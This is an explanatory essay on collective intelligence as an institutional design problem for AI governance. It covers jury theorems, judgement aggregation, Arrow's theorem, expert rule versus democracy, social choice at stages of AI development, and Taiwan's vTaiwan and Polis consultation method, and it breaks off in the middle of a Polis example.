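# Collective intelligence as a governance design problem: institutions that let groups set and pursue shared goals

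## What collective intelligence capabilities are

A *collective intelligence capability* is a decision-making technology, process or institution that expands a group's capacity to construct shared goals and cooperate towards them. Groups already use elections, markets, juries, standards committees and company boards to decide what they want and get it done. Since 2023, a small field centred on the term has treated such arrangements as something to research, build and test, with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as its main application.

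The term comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched in early 2023 with a whitepaper and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wanted to apply these capabilities to *transformative technology*, meaning technological advances that are highly likely to change society significantly. Their past examples are birth control, air travel and the Internet. They worry that a few people and institutions, working from a narrow set of assumptions, steer the early development of inventions that later affect nearly everyone.

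### The definition, piece by piece

A technology here is a tool, such as the software Polis, which collects short opinion statements and maps who agrees with whom. A process is a series of steps that people follow. An institution lasts longer and usually holds money or authority, as a court, university or company does. The founders draw no sharp lines between the three, and the distinctions matter little, since a city can hold a public assembly once, as a process, or write it into law as a permanent institution.

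*Constructing* shared goals means arriving at them, since a group may start with none. Its members may not have settled views on, say, the release of a new AI model, so an opinion poll only records what they happen to think that day. *Cooperating towards* goals means *execution*, in which those with the power to act turn the group's decision into action. CIP includes both parts when it describes collective intelligence as "how we set and execute on collective priorities".

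The word *expands* makes the definition comparative, so whether something counts depends on how well the group would have managed without it. The definition doesn't require the goals to be good, so a reliable encrypted chat that helped a cartel fix prices would qualify. The founders add that requirement separately, as an aim to direct technology towards the collective good, with continuing public input on what "good" means. The difficulty then becomes deciding who belongs to the group, because the cartel's customers are not in it.

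On this view, the big existing collective intelligence systems include capitalist markets and nation-state democracy, because both set goals and carry them out, however imperfectly. In a market, buyers decide what to spend money on, prices rise for whatever is scarce and wanted, and firms that notice can profit by supplying it. The result amounts to a set of priorities for the use of steel, labour and land, reached without a central decision, and a motive to act on them. In a democracy, voters and their representatives set the priorities, and ministries, tax offices and courts carry them out.

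CIP starts from these imperfections. It argues that markets reduce complex values to cost, profit and share price, that voting and representation only crudely approximate what people value, and that rigid democratic institutions have failed to coordinate on global crises. Its founders reason that humans made these systems to reach collective goals and can remake them. This probably overstates how deliberately the systems were designed, since markets developed largely without a designer. The founders themselves cite the economic calculation problem, which is that a central planner struggles to gather the information that prices carry. Replacing such a system may remove a function that nobody had documented.

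### Crowds and teams

Two older research traditions use the phrase "collective intelligence" for other things, and it is easy to borrow their evidence by mistake.

One capability is making accurate estimates by combining many people's guesses. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at a livestock fair in Plymouth, where 787 people had guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. The arithmetic that lets crowds do this is easiest to see with a mean. The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance, which measures how widely they spread. Suppose two people guess 1,100 and 1,300. Their average squared error is 10,004 and the variance is 10,000, which leaves 4. Their average guess of 1,200 is off by 2 pounds, so its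 squared error is indeed 4. If everyone guesses too high, averaging does not remove the error they share.

*AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) separates this "wisdom of crowds" from what collaborating groups achieve, and *Collective intelligence in teams*, a 2022 review, excludes it as belonging to a different level of analysis. For governance, the important difference is that an ox's weight is a fact a crowd can estimate, while whether a company should release a powerful model is not. Some parts of that question can be estimated, such as the likelihood of serious misuse within a year, and for those a crowd estimate or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, may help.

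The other tradition measures the ability of small teams. In 2010 Anita Woolley and four colleagues gave 192 groups a range of tasks. In their first study these included brainstorming uses for a brick, solving visual puzzles, reasoning about a moral problem, planning a shopping trip and typing a difficult text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain many correlated scores, found a single factor that explained about 43 to 44% of the variation. The researchers called it *c*, by analogy with *g*, the general factor in individual intelligence tests. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that *c* correlated at 0.52 with performance at computerised checkers in Woolley's first study and at 0.28 with an architectural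 design task in the second. Its correlation with the members' average intelligence was only about 0.15. Groups scored higher when their members read other people's emotions well and took more equal turns speaking.

Members of the original team found the same pattern in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014), where one factor explained 49% of the variation in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that communicated only by text. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) collected 14 studies covering 19 separate samples. In these studies, every attempt by Woolley and her affiliated co-authors to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt partly or completely failed.

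The pooled results from Rowe and colleagues do not settle the dispute over *c*. Across eight samples with 857 groups, *c* correlated at 0.26 with group performance on separate tasks, while members' average IQ correlated at 0.06 across five samples. However, Rowe and colleagues also cite three earlier and larger bodies of evidence in which average IQ correlated with group performance at about 0.28, close to the figure for *c*. Around 80% of the studies of *c* were also too small to detect the main effects reliably.

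More recent work has not settled whether *c* is a single factor. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) describes a meta-analysis by Woolley and her collaborators of 22 of their own studies, covering 1,356 groups, in which *c* explained 44% of the variation. The meta-analysis left out published studies that used other tests. In the paper's own experiment, two factors fitted the data better than one, but 29 groups of students is a small sample for deciding the question. Such disputes are common in intelligence research, and the safest reading is that some teams do better than others across a range of puzzles, and that a single factor may or may not explain why. *Superminds Test* (2026) nonetheless treats the factor as demonstrated and extends the idea to societies of AI agents.

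None of this would undermine CIP's programme or do much to support it. A team with a high *c* is good at tasks an experimenter has chosen, but choosing the task is half of what CIP means by collective intelligence. The replication record is still a reason for caution for anyone who builds tools for groups, since the people who invent a method are often the first to test it.

### Progress, participation, safety

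CIP's founders base their case for new capabilities on a problem they call the *transformative technology trilemma*. They hold that people arguing over a powerful technology assume they must make large trade-offs between progress (advancing what the technology can do), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). CIP describes three resulting failures. In each, a camp sacrifices one goal for another and keeps a basic amount of the third.

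*Capitalist acceleration* sacrifices safety for progress. Companies develop whatever is profitable, and the public takes part as consumers and investors. The founders picture many venture-funded startups in biotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most things that people can). They credit this path with the investment behind CRISPR, the gene-editing method, but also imagine a startup using it to edit pathogens.

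*Authoritarian technocracy* sacrifices participation instead. A few companies or states control the dangerous technology, on the theory that consulting everyone is too slow or produces worse decisions. The examples are the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a philosophical argument that some future invention might be destructive enough to make total surveillance necessary, and the Chinese government's response to Covid. The founders acknowledge that strict control may make a pandemic easier to manage, but the zero-Covid policy also led to protests and then a dramatic reversal.

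*Shared stagnation* gives up progress for participation. People who distrust technology and want local, direct decision-making use regulation, antitrust law or calls for degrowth to hold technology back. The founders see recent European Union policy as a move in this direction. They like its emphasis on privacy and shared power, but count underinvestment in nuclear power and medicine among its drawbacks.

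Few of the people described this way would recognise themselves. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that if a discovery made mass destruction easy enough, civilisation would need extremely effective policing and global governance to survive it. It expressly leaves open whether such powers would be desirable on balance. The European case is also debatable. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse considers the EU the most serious of the three big regulatory powers about human rights, and attributes its weak position in AI partly to its lack of a dominant technology sector. CIP was more careful in a shorter statement of its aims, where it wrote only that builders, technocrats and democrats "tend to" make these sacrifices.

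The list is also incomplete. There are six ways to trade one of the three goals for another, and the founders describe only three. The missing ones include giving up safety for participation, as when a developer publishes a dangerous model so that anyone can run it, and giving up progress for safety, as in a moratorium on risky research. These two are arguably the harder cases in AI policy.

Risse defines a trilemma strictly, as three goals that nobody can fully achieve together. CIP uses the word for a mistake people make, since its purpose is to find a fourth path that achieves all three. Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Privitera, the director of a centre on AI risk, took up the idea in *Time* in 2023. They argued that most people care about all three goals, and that believing otherwise hardens opponents against each other. But they conceded that there are real conflicts between the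 goals. For example, restricting the open release of a model that could help someone engineer a virus makes sense for safety, but open release keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.

They propose democratising oversight of the technology and restricting direct access to it. This is sensible, but it chooses one kind of participation over another. A researcher who wanted to run the model herself would instead get a say in choosing its overseers.

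CIP accepts that some trade-offs will remain, and asks that people make them in light of material outcomes and the best available information about preferences, "not preconceived assumptions". This reduces the trilemma to an empirical claim that the trade-offs are smaller or rarer than the camps suppose, and the whitepaper contains no measurements to support it. The whitepaper also doesn't answer the hardest opponents, who think the public would choose badly about catastrophic risk. They will not accept better preference-gathering as the way to decide how much the public's preferences should count.

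### Finding out what people want, and acting on it

The research programme has two halves. *Value elicitation* means finding out and combining what a group believes, wants and values. *Remaking technology institutions* means changing how the organisations that build technology raise money and make decisions, so that someone acts on what elicitation finds. In the launch post, Siddarth and colleagues said they put "pilots over papers", and both halves came with a list of things to try.

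Most methods of value elicitation draw on a few basic operations. *Aggregation* combines separate votes, ratings or bets into one result by a fixed rule, most familiarly by counting ballots. CIP points to newer rules such as quadratic voting, which lets people cast several votes on an issue they care about. The number of credits they use is the square of the number of votes, so three votes use nine credits. *Deliberation* is the exchange of reasons and information before people decide. It can change the opinions that aggregation takes as given.

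*Sortition* is the choice of participants by lottery, usually balanced to match the population on traits such as age and sex, so that the group is not made up mainly of the most motivated volunteers. A *citizens' assembly* is a body chosen by sortition that learns about a question, deliberates, and makes recommendations or decisions, often by a vote. *Bridging* means favouring statements that have support from people who usually disagree with each other. Under a bridging rule, a statement with 55% support spread across two hostile camps can beat one with 60% support that comes almost entirely from the larger camp.

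"Elicitation" is a slightly awkward name because it suggests that people already hold the values, while the definition includes constructing goals. A quick rating exercise suits existing values, while a week of deliberation lets people construct goals, and the two methods can give different answers to the same question. The early projects included both approaches. CIP planned a citizens' assembly on decisions about deploying language models, and it was testing *liquid democracy*, in which each person votes directly or hands the vote to someone they trust, as a way to design online recommendation systems.

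The institutional half starts from the complaint that the venture-funded startup has become the default way to organise work on new technology. In CIP's view, that form suits businesses with few physical assets and little need for accountability, but is dangerous for building infrastructure on which a society depends. The main proposed remedy was a "CI Corporation", a company that caps its investors' returns. The founders also suggested that organisations could elect their boards democratically, or replace one board member with a collective decision process. They hoped to see several new structures in use within 18 months. However, Siddarth and colleagues disclosed in the launch post that their funding came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed the previous November, and that they were unsure they could spend it.

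The two halves have since developed unequally. The main projects in *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) review of 2025, are Global Dialogues, a series of worldwide public consultations, and Weval, a system for turning public priorities into tests of AI models. The review does not mention a CI Corporation. Execution now depends on AI companies and governments choosing to use the tests. CIP reports that its evaluations influenced model tuning and release planning, but it does not identify a release that a company stopped or changed because of them.

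## Why public input or expert judgement alone may not be enough

In their launch post, Siddarth and colleagues wrote that good decision-making needs intentional design, not only public input or good decisions by experts. Both public input and expert judgement have a stronger case than this suggests. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 supports public input, and most passengers are glad that specialists alone decide whether an aircraft may fly.

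List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, distinguish *epistemic* democrats, who value democracy because it tends to find the right answer, from *procedural* democrats, who hold that a fair procedure makes an answer right. On the procedural view, there is no independent standard by which the public could be mistaken. The epistemic claim can be checked, at least in part, with arithmetic.

### Many voters, one source

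The French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, like separate tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. For an odd number *n* of voters, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

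If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. List and Goodin calculate 75.3% for 11 such voters and 97.9% for 101, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. This is the strongest argument for asking many people and counting their votes, since 101 mediocre judges outperform nearly any expert. But when each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

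Adding voters helps less when their judgements aren't independent. Suppose voters who are each right 60% of the time share one source, such as a newspaper, a briefing or a chatbot, which is also right 60% of the time. They all copy it on 30% of questions and think for themselves on the rest. When they copy, the group is only as accurate as one voter, so its overall accuracy is 0.7 × *Pₙ* + 0.3 × 0.6, where *Pₙ* is the accuracy of a majority vote among *n* independent voters. Since *Pₙ* can't exceed 1, the group's accuracy can't exceed 88%, however many voters are added.

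The result is worse if each voter decides separately whether to copy the source, again 30% of the time. When the source is right, each voter is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. When the source is wrong, that probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is below one half, so the majority vote of a large group will be wrong too. The table compares the three situations.

| Number of voters | Independent voters | All copy on the same 30% of questions | Each copies 30% of the time, separately |
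|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 87% | 62% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 88% | 60% |

In the last column, 11 voters do better than 101 because a small group sometimes overrules its source by chance. A very large crowd is right exactly as often as the source it copies. Individual voters are right 60% of the time in every column, so testing them one by one would not reveal the problem. A reliable source can also do harm, which is the paradox in *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023). If the source in the last column were right 90% of the time, a very large crowd would be too, whereas independent voters would be right close to 100% of the time.

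A secret ballot doesn't solve this, because voters who never influence one another still share evidence, concepts and methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), these common causes usually push their errors in the same direction. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. It treats votes as independent only after taking the common causes into account. It also requires voters' chance of being right to be any given distance above 50% at least as often as it is the same distance below. The third column of the table meets this condition, but the last does not, because voters there have a 42% chance of being right on four questions in ten and never a 58% chance.

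In a public consultation, the briefing material may matter more than the number of participants. Increasing the number of participants from 101 to 1,001 adds about one percentage point in the third column. Adding a second source with different blind spots could add much more, but only if participants do more than copy it.

Deliberation is one possible improvement. It gives people more sources in common, which makes their votes less independent, but it also gives each person more to reason from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours deliberation on the conjecture that it usually improves individual judgement, though it acknowledges that groups also spread misleading evidence and follow bad leaders. The conjecture is plausible, but the theorems cannot establish it and show only what would follow if it were true.

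Real choices often have more than two options, but this is less of a problem for the theorem. List and Goodin proved that the theorem still holds when voters are right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct one of four options, and 30%, 20% and 10% chances of choosing the others, the correct option wins the most votes 51% of the time with 11 voters and 87% of the time with 101.

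The voting rule can also give people a reason to hide what they think, even when they all want the right answer. Suppose a juror on a panel of nine believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split evenly, and in that case four competent colleagues think he is innocent. This may be enough to make her vote to acquit. If the others reasoned the same way, the votes would contain none of the jury's knowledge. Adjusting the rule can restore honest voting, although probably few people vote this strategically.

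A bigger limit for AI governance is that every jury theorem assumes a correct answer exists before the group votes. Galton's ox had a true weight, but a decision to accept a risk may have no such answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral facts could still qualify if a society has already constructed them by the time of the decision. But CIP also wants groups to construct their goals as they go, and Condorcet's theorem does not support that part of the work.

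### How consistent people make an inconsistent group

Counting votes can fail even when everyone reasons well. Suppose a three-member committee must decide whether a company should release a model. The members agree that the company should hold the model back if and only if the model is dangerous without safeguards and the safeguards are inadequate. They vote on each of these two conditions and on whether the company should hold the model back.

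| | The model is dangerous without safeguards | The safeguards are inadequate | Do not release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a three-member committee should hold a model back only if the model is dangerous and its safeguards are poor. A believes both and votes to hold it back. B thinks the model is dangerous but trusts the safeguards, and C thinks the safeguards are poor but the model is harmless, so both vote to release it. Each member is consistent, but the committee votes to release the model even though a majority accepts each reason for holding it back.

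Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2001) proved that no procedure can always produce consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent views the members may hold, gives the members equal weight, and applies the same rule to every statement.

The committee can still reach a decision if it gives up one of these conditions. If it votes only on the two reasons and derives the conclusion from them, the company holds the model back, but if it votes only on the conclusion, the company releases it. The three members hold the same opinions in both cases, so whoever writes the voting procedure in effect decides whether the model is released.

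Voting on the reasons seems better for a body that has to explain its decisions or treat the next model the same way, because it leaves reasons that others can apply. But it overrules two of the three members on the only question with consequences. A committee should at least choose between the methods before anyone knows which result each would give.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting stays consistent, whatever the agenda, if the members can be lined up so that, on every statement, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The three members above cannot be lined up this way. With A in the middle, both reasons divide the line cleanly, but on the conclusion A is the only supporter and stands between two opponents. With B or C in the middle, one of the reasons doesn't divide the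 line cleanly. Discussion might bring a group closer to such an ordering if it leads people to see the dispute as one between more and less caution, but this isn't guaranteed.

Replacing the public with specialists does not remove the dilemma, because it depends on how votes combine, regardless of how much the voters know. Three professors of computer security could produce the same table of votes, and the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* applies the dilemma to expert panels.

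### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The dilemma concerns judgements about what is true. In a sequel, List and Pettit (2004) compared it with older results about preferences, where groups can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose three people rank three policies for a new model: open release, restricted access and no release. The first person prefers them in that order. The second prefers restricted access, then no release, then open release. The third most wants no release, but prefers open release to restricted access because she thinks restriction concentrates power in the company.

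Open release beats restricted access, restricted access beats no release, and no release beats open release, each by two votes to one, so every option loses to one of the others. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then matches the winner against the third, the third option always wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could avoid such trouble. The rule should turn individual rankings into a group ranking without cycles, a requirement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls Social Ordering. He set four further conditions:

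- The rule works for any rankings that people might have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, so nobody's opinion of a third option can affect it.

Each condition looks modest, but Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all of them except in the simplest cases. These include choices between two options, for which majority voting works well.

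The theorem shows that every rule will break a condition for some possible set of rankings. It does not show how often such rankings occur or how bad the failure is. Some people conclude from it that democracy is impossible or that the will of the people is meaningless, but neither follows. A designer can also choose which condition to drop. Many familiar voting systems break the last one, so a third candidate with no chance of winning can change which of the other two wins, a defect that people have tolerated for a long time.

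One way to avoid a cycle is to look for agreement on what the dispute is about. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycle if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options nearer to their own favourite. Morreau (2025) explains in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings that produce the cycle cannot fit on any such line. In the example, the third person's ranking does not fit the line from open to closed because she puts the middle option, restricted access, last. If she ranked it second, it would beat both alternatives.

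Another way around Arrow's theorem is to use richer information. The rules it covers use only rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most specialists have moved past the negative reading of the theorem and now study the trade-offs between procedures and what becomes possible when they relax its assumptions. This is roughly what CIP means by "design", though the specialists adopted the approach some decades earlier.

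### The case for experts, and its limits

If voters' errors cluster and procedures can determine outcomes, leaving the decision to people who know the subject can seem attractive. An expert will sometimes outperform a crowd of any size, as when the expert is right 90% of the time and the crowd's accuracy cannot exceed 88%. Lundberg argues in *The Importance of Expertise in Group Decisions* that a single expert may do better than a group whenever opinions are correlated and the group ignores this, as a majority vote does. He adds that a population investing in knowledge should train a small elite rather than educate everyone a little.

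Adding less able members can harm a good committee. If an expert who is right 80% of the time is joined by two colleagues who judge independently and are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 74.4% of the time. Without the expert, a majority vote needs 17 of the weaker judges to do slightly better than the expert alone. A small public panel with equal votes may therefore be the worst option for a technical question.

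The philosopher Jason Brennan adds a moral argument in *Against Democracy* (2016). A jury that convicts someone without paying attention to the evidence wrongs the defendant, even if every juror cast a proper vote. Brennan thinks that ignorant voters wrong their fellow citizens in a similar way, because everyone has to live with the result. He defends *epistocracy*, in which people with more knowledge have more political power (for example, through extra votes), provided that it works better than democracy in practice. The argument has obvious force for advanced AI, where mistakes could harm many people who had no part in the decision.

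The case for expert rule depends largely on whether anyone can identify the competent. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens judge politics better than others. But he argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who they are, and that those without a vote could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. A university degree, for instance, may be a poor guide to political judgement. Estlund also denies that knowing better gives someone the right to rule, just as a doctor may know what would be good for a patient and still have no right to impose it.

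The objection that experts are hard to identify is weaker for narrow technical questions. It is fairly easy to tell who can test a model for security flaws, but much harder to tell who can judge how much risk a society should accept. A security expert's opinion on acceptable risk might be no better than a bus driver's. Even on technical matters, past accuracy is better evidence of expertise than credentials are. A later section examines experts' forecasting records.

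Experts also share blind spots. They may have learned the same methods, read the same papers and worked for the same few companies, and shared sources limit their accuracy as a group, just as they do for everyone else. If experts are right 80% of the time, but on 30% of questions they all rely on a single test that is also right 80% of the time, even an enormous panel cannot exceed 94% accuracy, though this is still better than 88%. The more serious worry is that they would all be wrong about the same things and nobody on the panel would notice.

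### Does diversity beat ability?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses this worry to argue for including everyone. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she holds that a group's success depends on both how able its members are and how differently they think, and that including many people is a good way to get those differences. She relies partly on Condorcet and on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, which its admirers sum up as "diversity trumps ability".

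For example, a team might start with one of three draft solutions and pass it round until nobody can improve it. One solver, X, can get from the first two drafts to the best solution but gets stuck on the third. Another, Y, can make progress only on the third. X is more able, since she succeeds from two of the three drafts. But two people who think exactly like X still get stuck on the third draft, while X and Y together always reach the best solution.

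Hong and Page generalised this. They assumed that no solver always succeeds alone, that for any solution short of the best, someone in the pool can improve it, and that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better. Under these assumptions, a randomly chosen team will beat a team of the best individual performers if the pool and the teams are large enough.

The proof supports less than the slogan suggests. A large enough pool contains many copies of each kind of solver, so the team of top performers consists entirely of copies of the single best one, while the random team is large enough to contain every kind. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial and cannot support conclusions about real groups. She is mostly right, because the theorem compares a team that has all the available skills with one that, by construction, has only one person's.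 Brennan also doubts that ordinary voters meet the theorem's assumptions.

The small example still holds despite the criticism, because X does need Y. But it shows the argument's limit, since a third person who gets stuck on every draft would add nothing. It therefore makes sense to look for people who know things the experts don't, such as nurses when a hospital is buying a diagnostic system. Organizers might find them by careful invitation as well as by lottery. Landemore later proposed a citizens' assembly on frontier AI, but this theorem alone isn't enough to justify it.

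The theorem also doesn't apply to conflicts of value, because it assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as better. Someone who wants faster medical research and someone who wants fewer catastrophic risks may disagree about that. In such disputes, the case for including the public is that people have a claim to a say in what affects them, whether or not they are better than experts at solving problems.

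### Where collective decisions can enter AI development

The sensible division of labour would have experts estimate what an AI system can do and the public decide what to accept. This is hard to apply because the two kinds of question are mixed together at every stage of building the system. Two recent frameworks are meant to make the choices explicit.

The *Democracy Levels* framework, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, grades how much power the public has. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as ranging from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. The scale is useful because companies can describe very different things as public participation. For example, a survey that a developer may ignore might use the same participants and software as a vote that it must obey. The framework leaves open which decisions should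 be democratic.

Bachmann and colleagues take up that question by going through the development of an AI system stage by stage and matching each choice to a known problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

| Stage | What people would decide | Matching problem |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a use | Which tests a system must pass, and with what scores | Choosing several winners; taking a median |
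| Collecting data | The mix of sources, and what to exclude | Dividing a whole into shares |
| Labelling data | Which label fits an example | Voting on a fact, or recording the range of views |
| Choosing a design | Which workable design to use | Choosing one winner, or using vetoes |
| Fine-tuning | Which principles the system should follow | Choosing several winners |
| Running the system | Which sources and principles guide its answers | Dividing a whole into shares; applying principles agreed in advance |

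If a decision uses the median of several groups' answers, for example, a group gains nothing by exaggerating, so it may as well be honest. Suppose five groups name the highest error rate they would accept in a system that filters job applications, and they answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%. The average is 10.2%, and the last group can raise it to 20.2% by changing its answer to 90%. The median is 3% in both cases.

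Choosing several winners raises a similar problem. If 60 out of 100 people support one set of safety tests and 40 support another, picking the three most popular tests gives the majority all three. A proportional rule would give the majority two and the minority one. Choosing the tests and the required scores together is harder, and Bachmann and colleagues know of no earlier work on how to do it fairly.

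The difference between facts and values affects how developers should use annotators' labels. If annotators disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, there is a correct answer to find, so Condorcet's approach makes sense. If they disagree about whether a joke is offensive, a single majority label discards legitimate disagreement, and developers can instead train the system on the full distribution of answers.

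Experts can most easily take over the public's share of decisions about a model's technical design, because developers can always reply that a popular option would not work. Bachmann and colleagues suggest either letting engineers list workable designs for the public to choose from, or letting the public veto designs with unacceptable effects, such as very high energy use. Both are reasonable, but the first gives a lot of power to the engineers who write the list.

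They also propose a way to test the finished system. They treat it as a function that takes a user's request *X* and the stated preferences *P₁* to *Pₙ* of the people it affects, and returns an answer *Y*:

$$f(X, P_1, \ldots, P_n) = Y$$

One example is a chatbot that helps secondary school students choose a university course. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want information about scholarships, and each university wants a prominent place for itself. Social choice theory supplies standards for judging the chatbot's answers. One of these, *participation*, requires that nobody gets an answer they consider worse because they stated a preference. A tester can run the system with and without each group's input and count how often it violates this standard. A simpler check compares the chatbot's answer with one produced without anyone's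 input. If everyone prefers the answer produced without input, the consultation has made things worse.

A chatbot that ignores all preferences perfectly satisfies *anonymity*, the standard that everyone's preferences count equally, even though this standard sounds essential to democracy. Anonymity also forbids giving more weight to the people a system affects most. In the example, a small university might reasonably complain if the chatbot never mentioned it over thousands of relevant requests, even if each answer was defensible on its own. Bachmann and colleagues therefore also want to measure fairness over time.

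Bachmann and colleagues set out possible decisions but do not test any of them. They do not say who should count as affected, and they leave the monitoring of systems after release to other kinds of governance, although some of the worst problems may appear only then. They think the public should also decide how much weight each group receives, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advice, but someone has to choose the council. They leave the developer out of the list of stakeholders, reasoning that it ultimately decides what the function *f* looks like, so a company could run every vote in the table and remain free to ignore the results.

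## Taiwan's online consultations and the Polis method

vTaiwan is a public consultation process that officials and volunteer programmers in Taiwan set up after 2014, mostly to work out rules for the digital economy. Its best-known case is a 2015 consultation on the ride-hailing company Uber. The volunteers ran that consultation on Polis, the opinion-mapping software, which users from Austria's national climate assembly to the AI company Anthropic have since adopted. Unlike a company that can run a vote and ignore it, Taiwan's government undertook to answer the results.

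### From a protest movement to a consultation process

Moats and Tseng recount in *Sorting a Public?* that the Sunflower Movement of 2014 challenged a style of government that its critics found paternalistic. That December, Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio, went to a hackathon held by g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, she asked for volunteers to build a platform where the entire nation could discuss policy, and they built vTaiwan.

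In a consultation, the organisers first choose an issue and explain it to the public, who then give their opinions online. Scholars and officials respond in a public broadcast. Government and volunteers then jointly run an in-person meeting of the interested parties. Finally, the government agrees to act on each point of consensus or explain why it cannot yet do so.

vTaiwan's results are not binding, meaning the responsible body does not have to carry them out, but it must explain each refusal, which makes the results harder to ignore quietly. vTaiwan worked well on its first topic, a law for closely held companies (firms with few shareholders). The consultation opened in February 2015 and drew about 200 suggestions. Parliament passed the resulting bill, which the British innovation foundation Nesta lists among vTaiwan's achievements. Uber was a harder subject because taxi drivers' incomes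 were at stake.

### How Polis finds agreement

A Polis participant sees one statement at a time, of up to 140 characters, and can agree, disagree or pass. She can also write statements for others to vote on, but she cannot reply to anyone else's. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who later became Taiwan's first digital minister, told MIT Technology Review that people stop wasting time on divisive statements once the reply button is gone (*The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*). But without replies, nobody can ask an author what she meant or answer her argument. Polis by itself therefore involves little deliberation, and vTaiwan had to leave most of that to its meetings.

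*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the software's developers, describes how Polis processes votes. The software puts them in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where 1 means agree, −1 disagree and 0 pass. Hardly anyone votes on every statement, so Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes that statement received. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements, because they would otherwise clump in the middle of the map for lack of data.

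If there are 98 statements, each row is a point in a space with 98 dimensions. *Principal components analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which these points are most spread out, and then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Polis uses the two directions as the axes of a flat map, on which people who voted alike tend to be close together. Polis also corrects for missing votes by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*Cₚ*), where *C* is the number of statements and *Cₚ* is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 out of 100 statements, this doubles the distance.

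In the Uber consultation, the first axis ran from supporters of the company to opponents and accounted for 22% of the variance in the votes. The second accounted for 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70% of the variance. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that PCA was not designed for this kind of yes-or-no data.

*K-means clustering* then divides the people on the map into groups. The algorithm places *k* centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that gives the most compact and separate groups. It switches to a new number only after that number has come out best four times in a row, so that the number of groups doesn't keep changing as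 votes come in. Because Polis never tries a single group, it splits even people who largely agree into at least two.

Polis uses the groups to look for statements that all of them support. For a group *g* and a statement *c*, let *N* be the number of members who voted on the statement, including those who passed, and *Nₐ* the number who agreed. The estimated rate of agreement *Pₐ* and the *group-aware consensus* *Cₐ* are

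$$P_a(g,c) = \frac{1 + N_a(g,c)}{2 + N(g,c)}, \qquad C_a(c) = \prod_{g} P_a(g,c)$$

The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from pushing the estimate to an extreme. A group that has not voted yet gets an estimate of 1/2, and a single agreement gives 2/3 instead of 100%. With 90 agreements out of 100 votes, the estimate is 89% instead of 90%, so the adjustment hardly matters. The second formula multiplies the estimates for all the groups.

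Suppose 1,000 people vote on two statements, and 700 of them belong to one group and 300 to the other.

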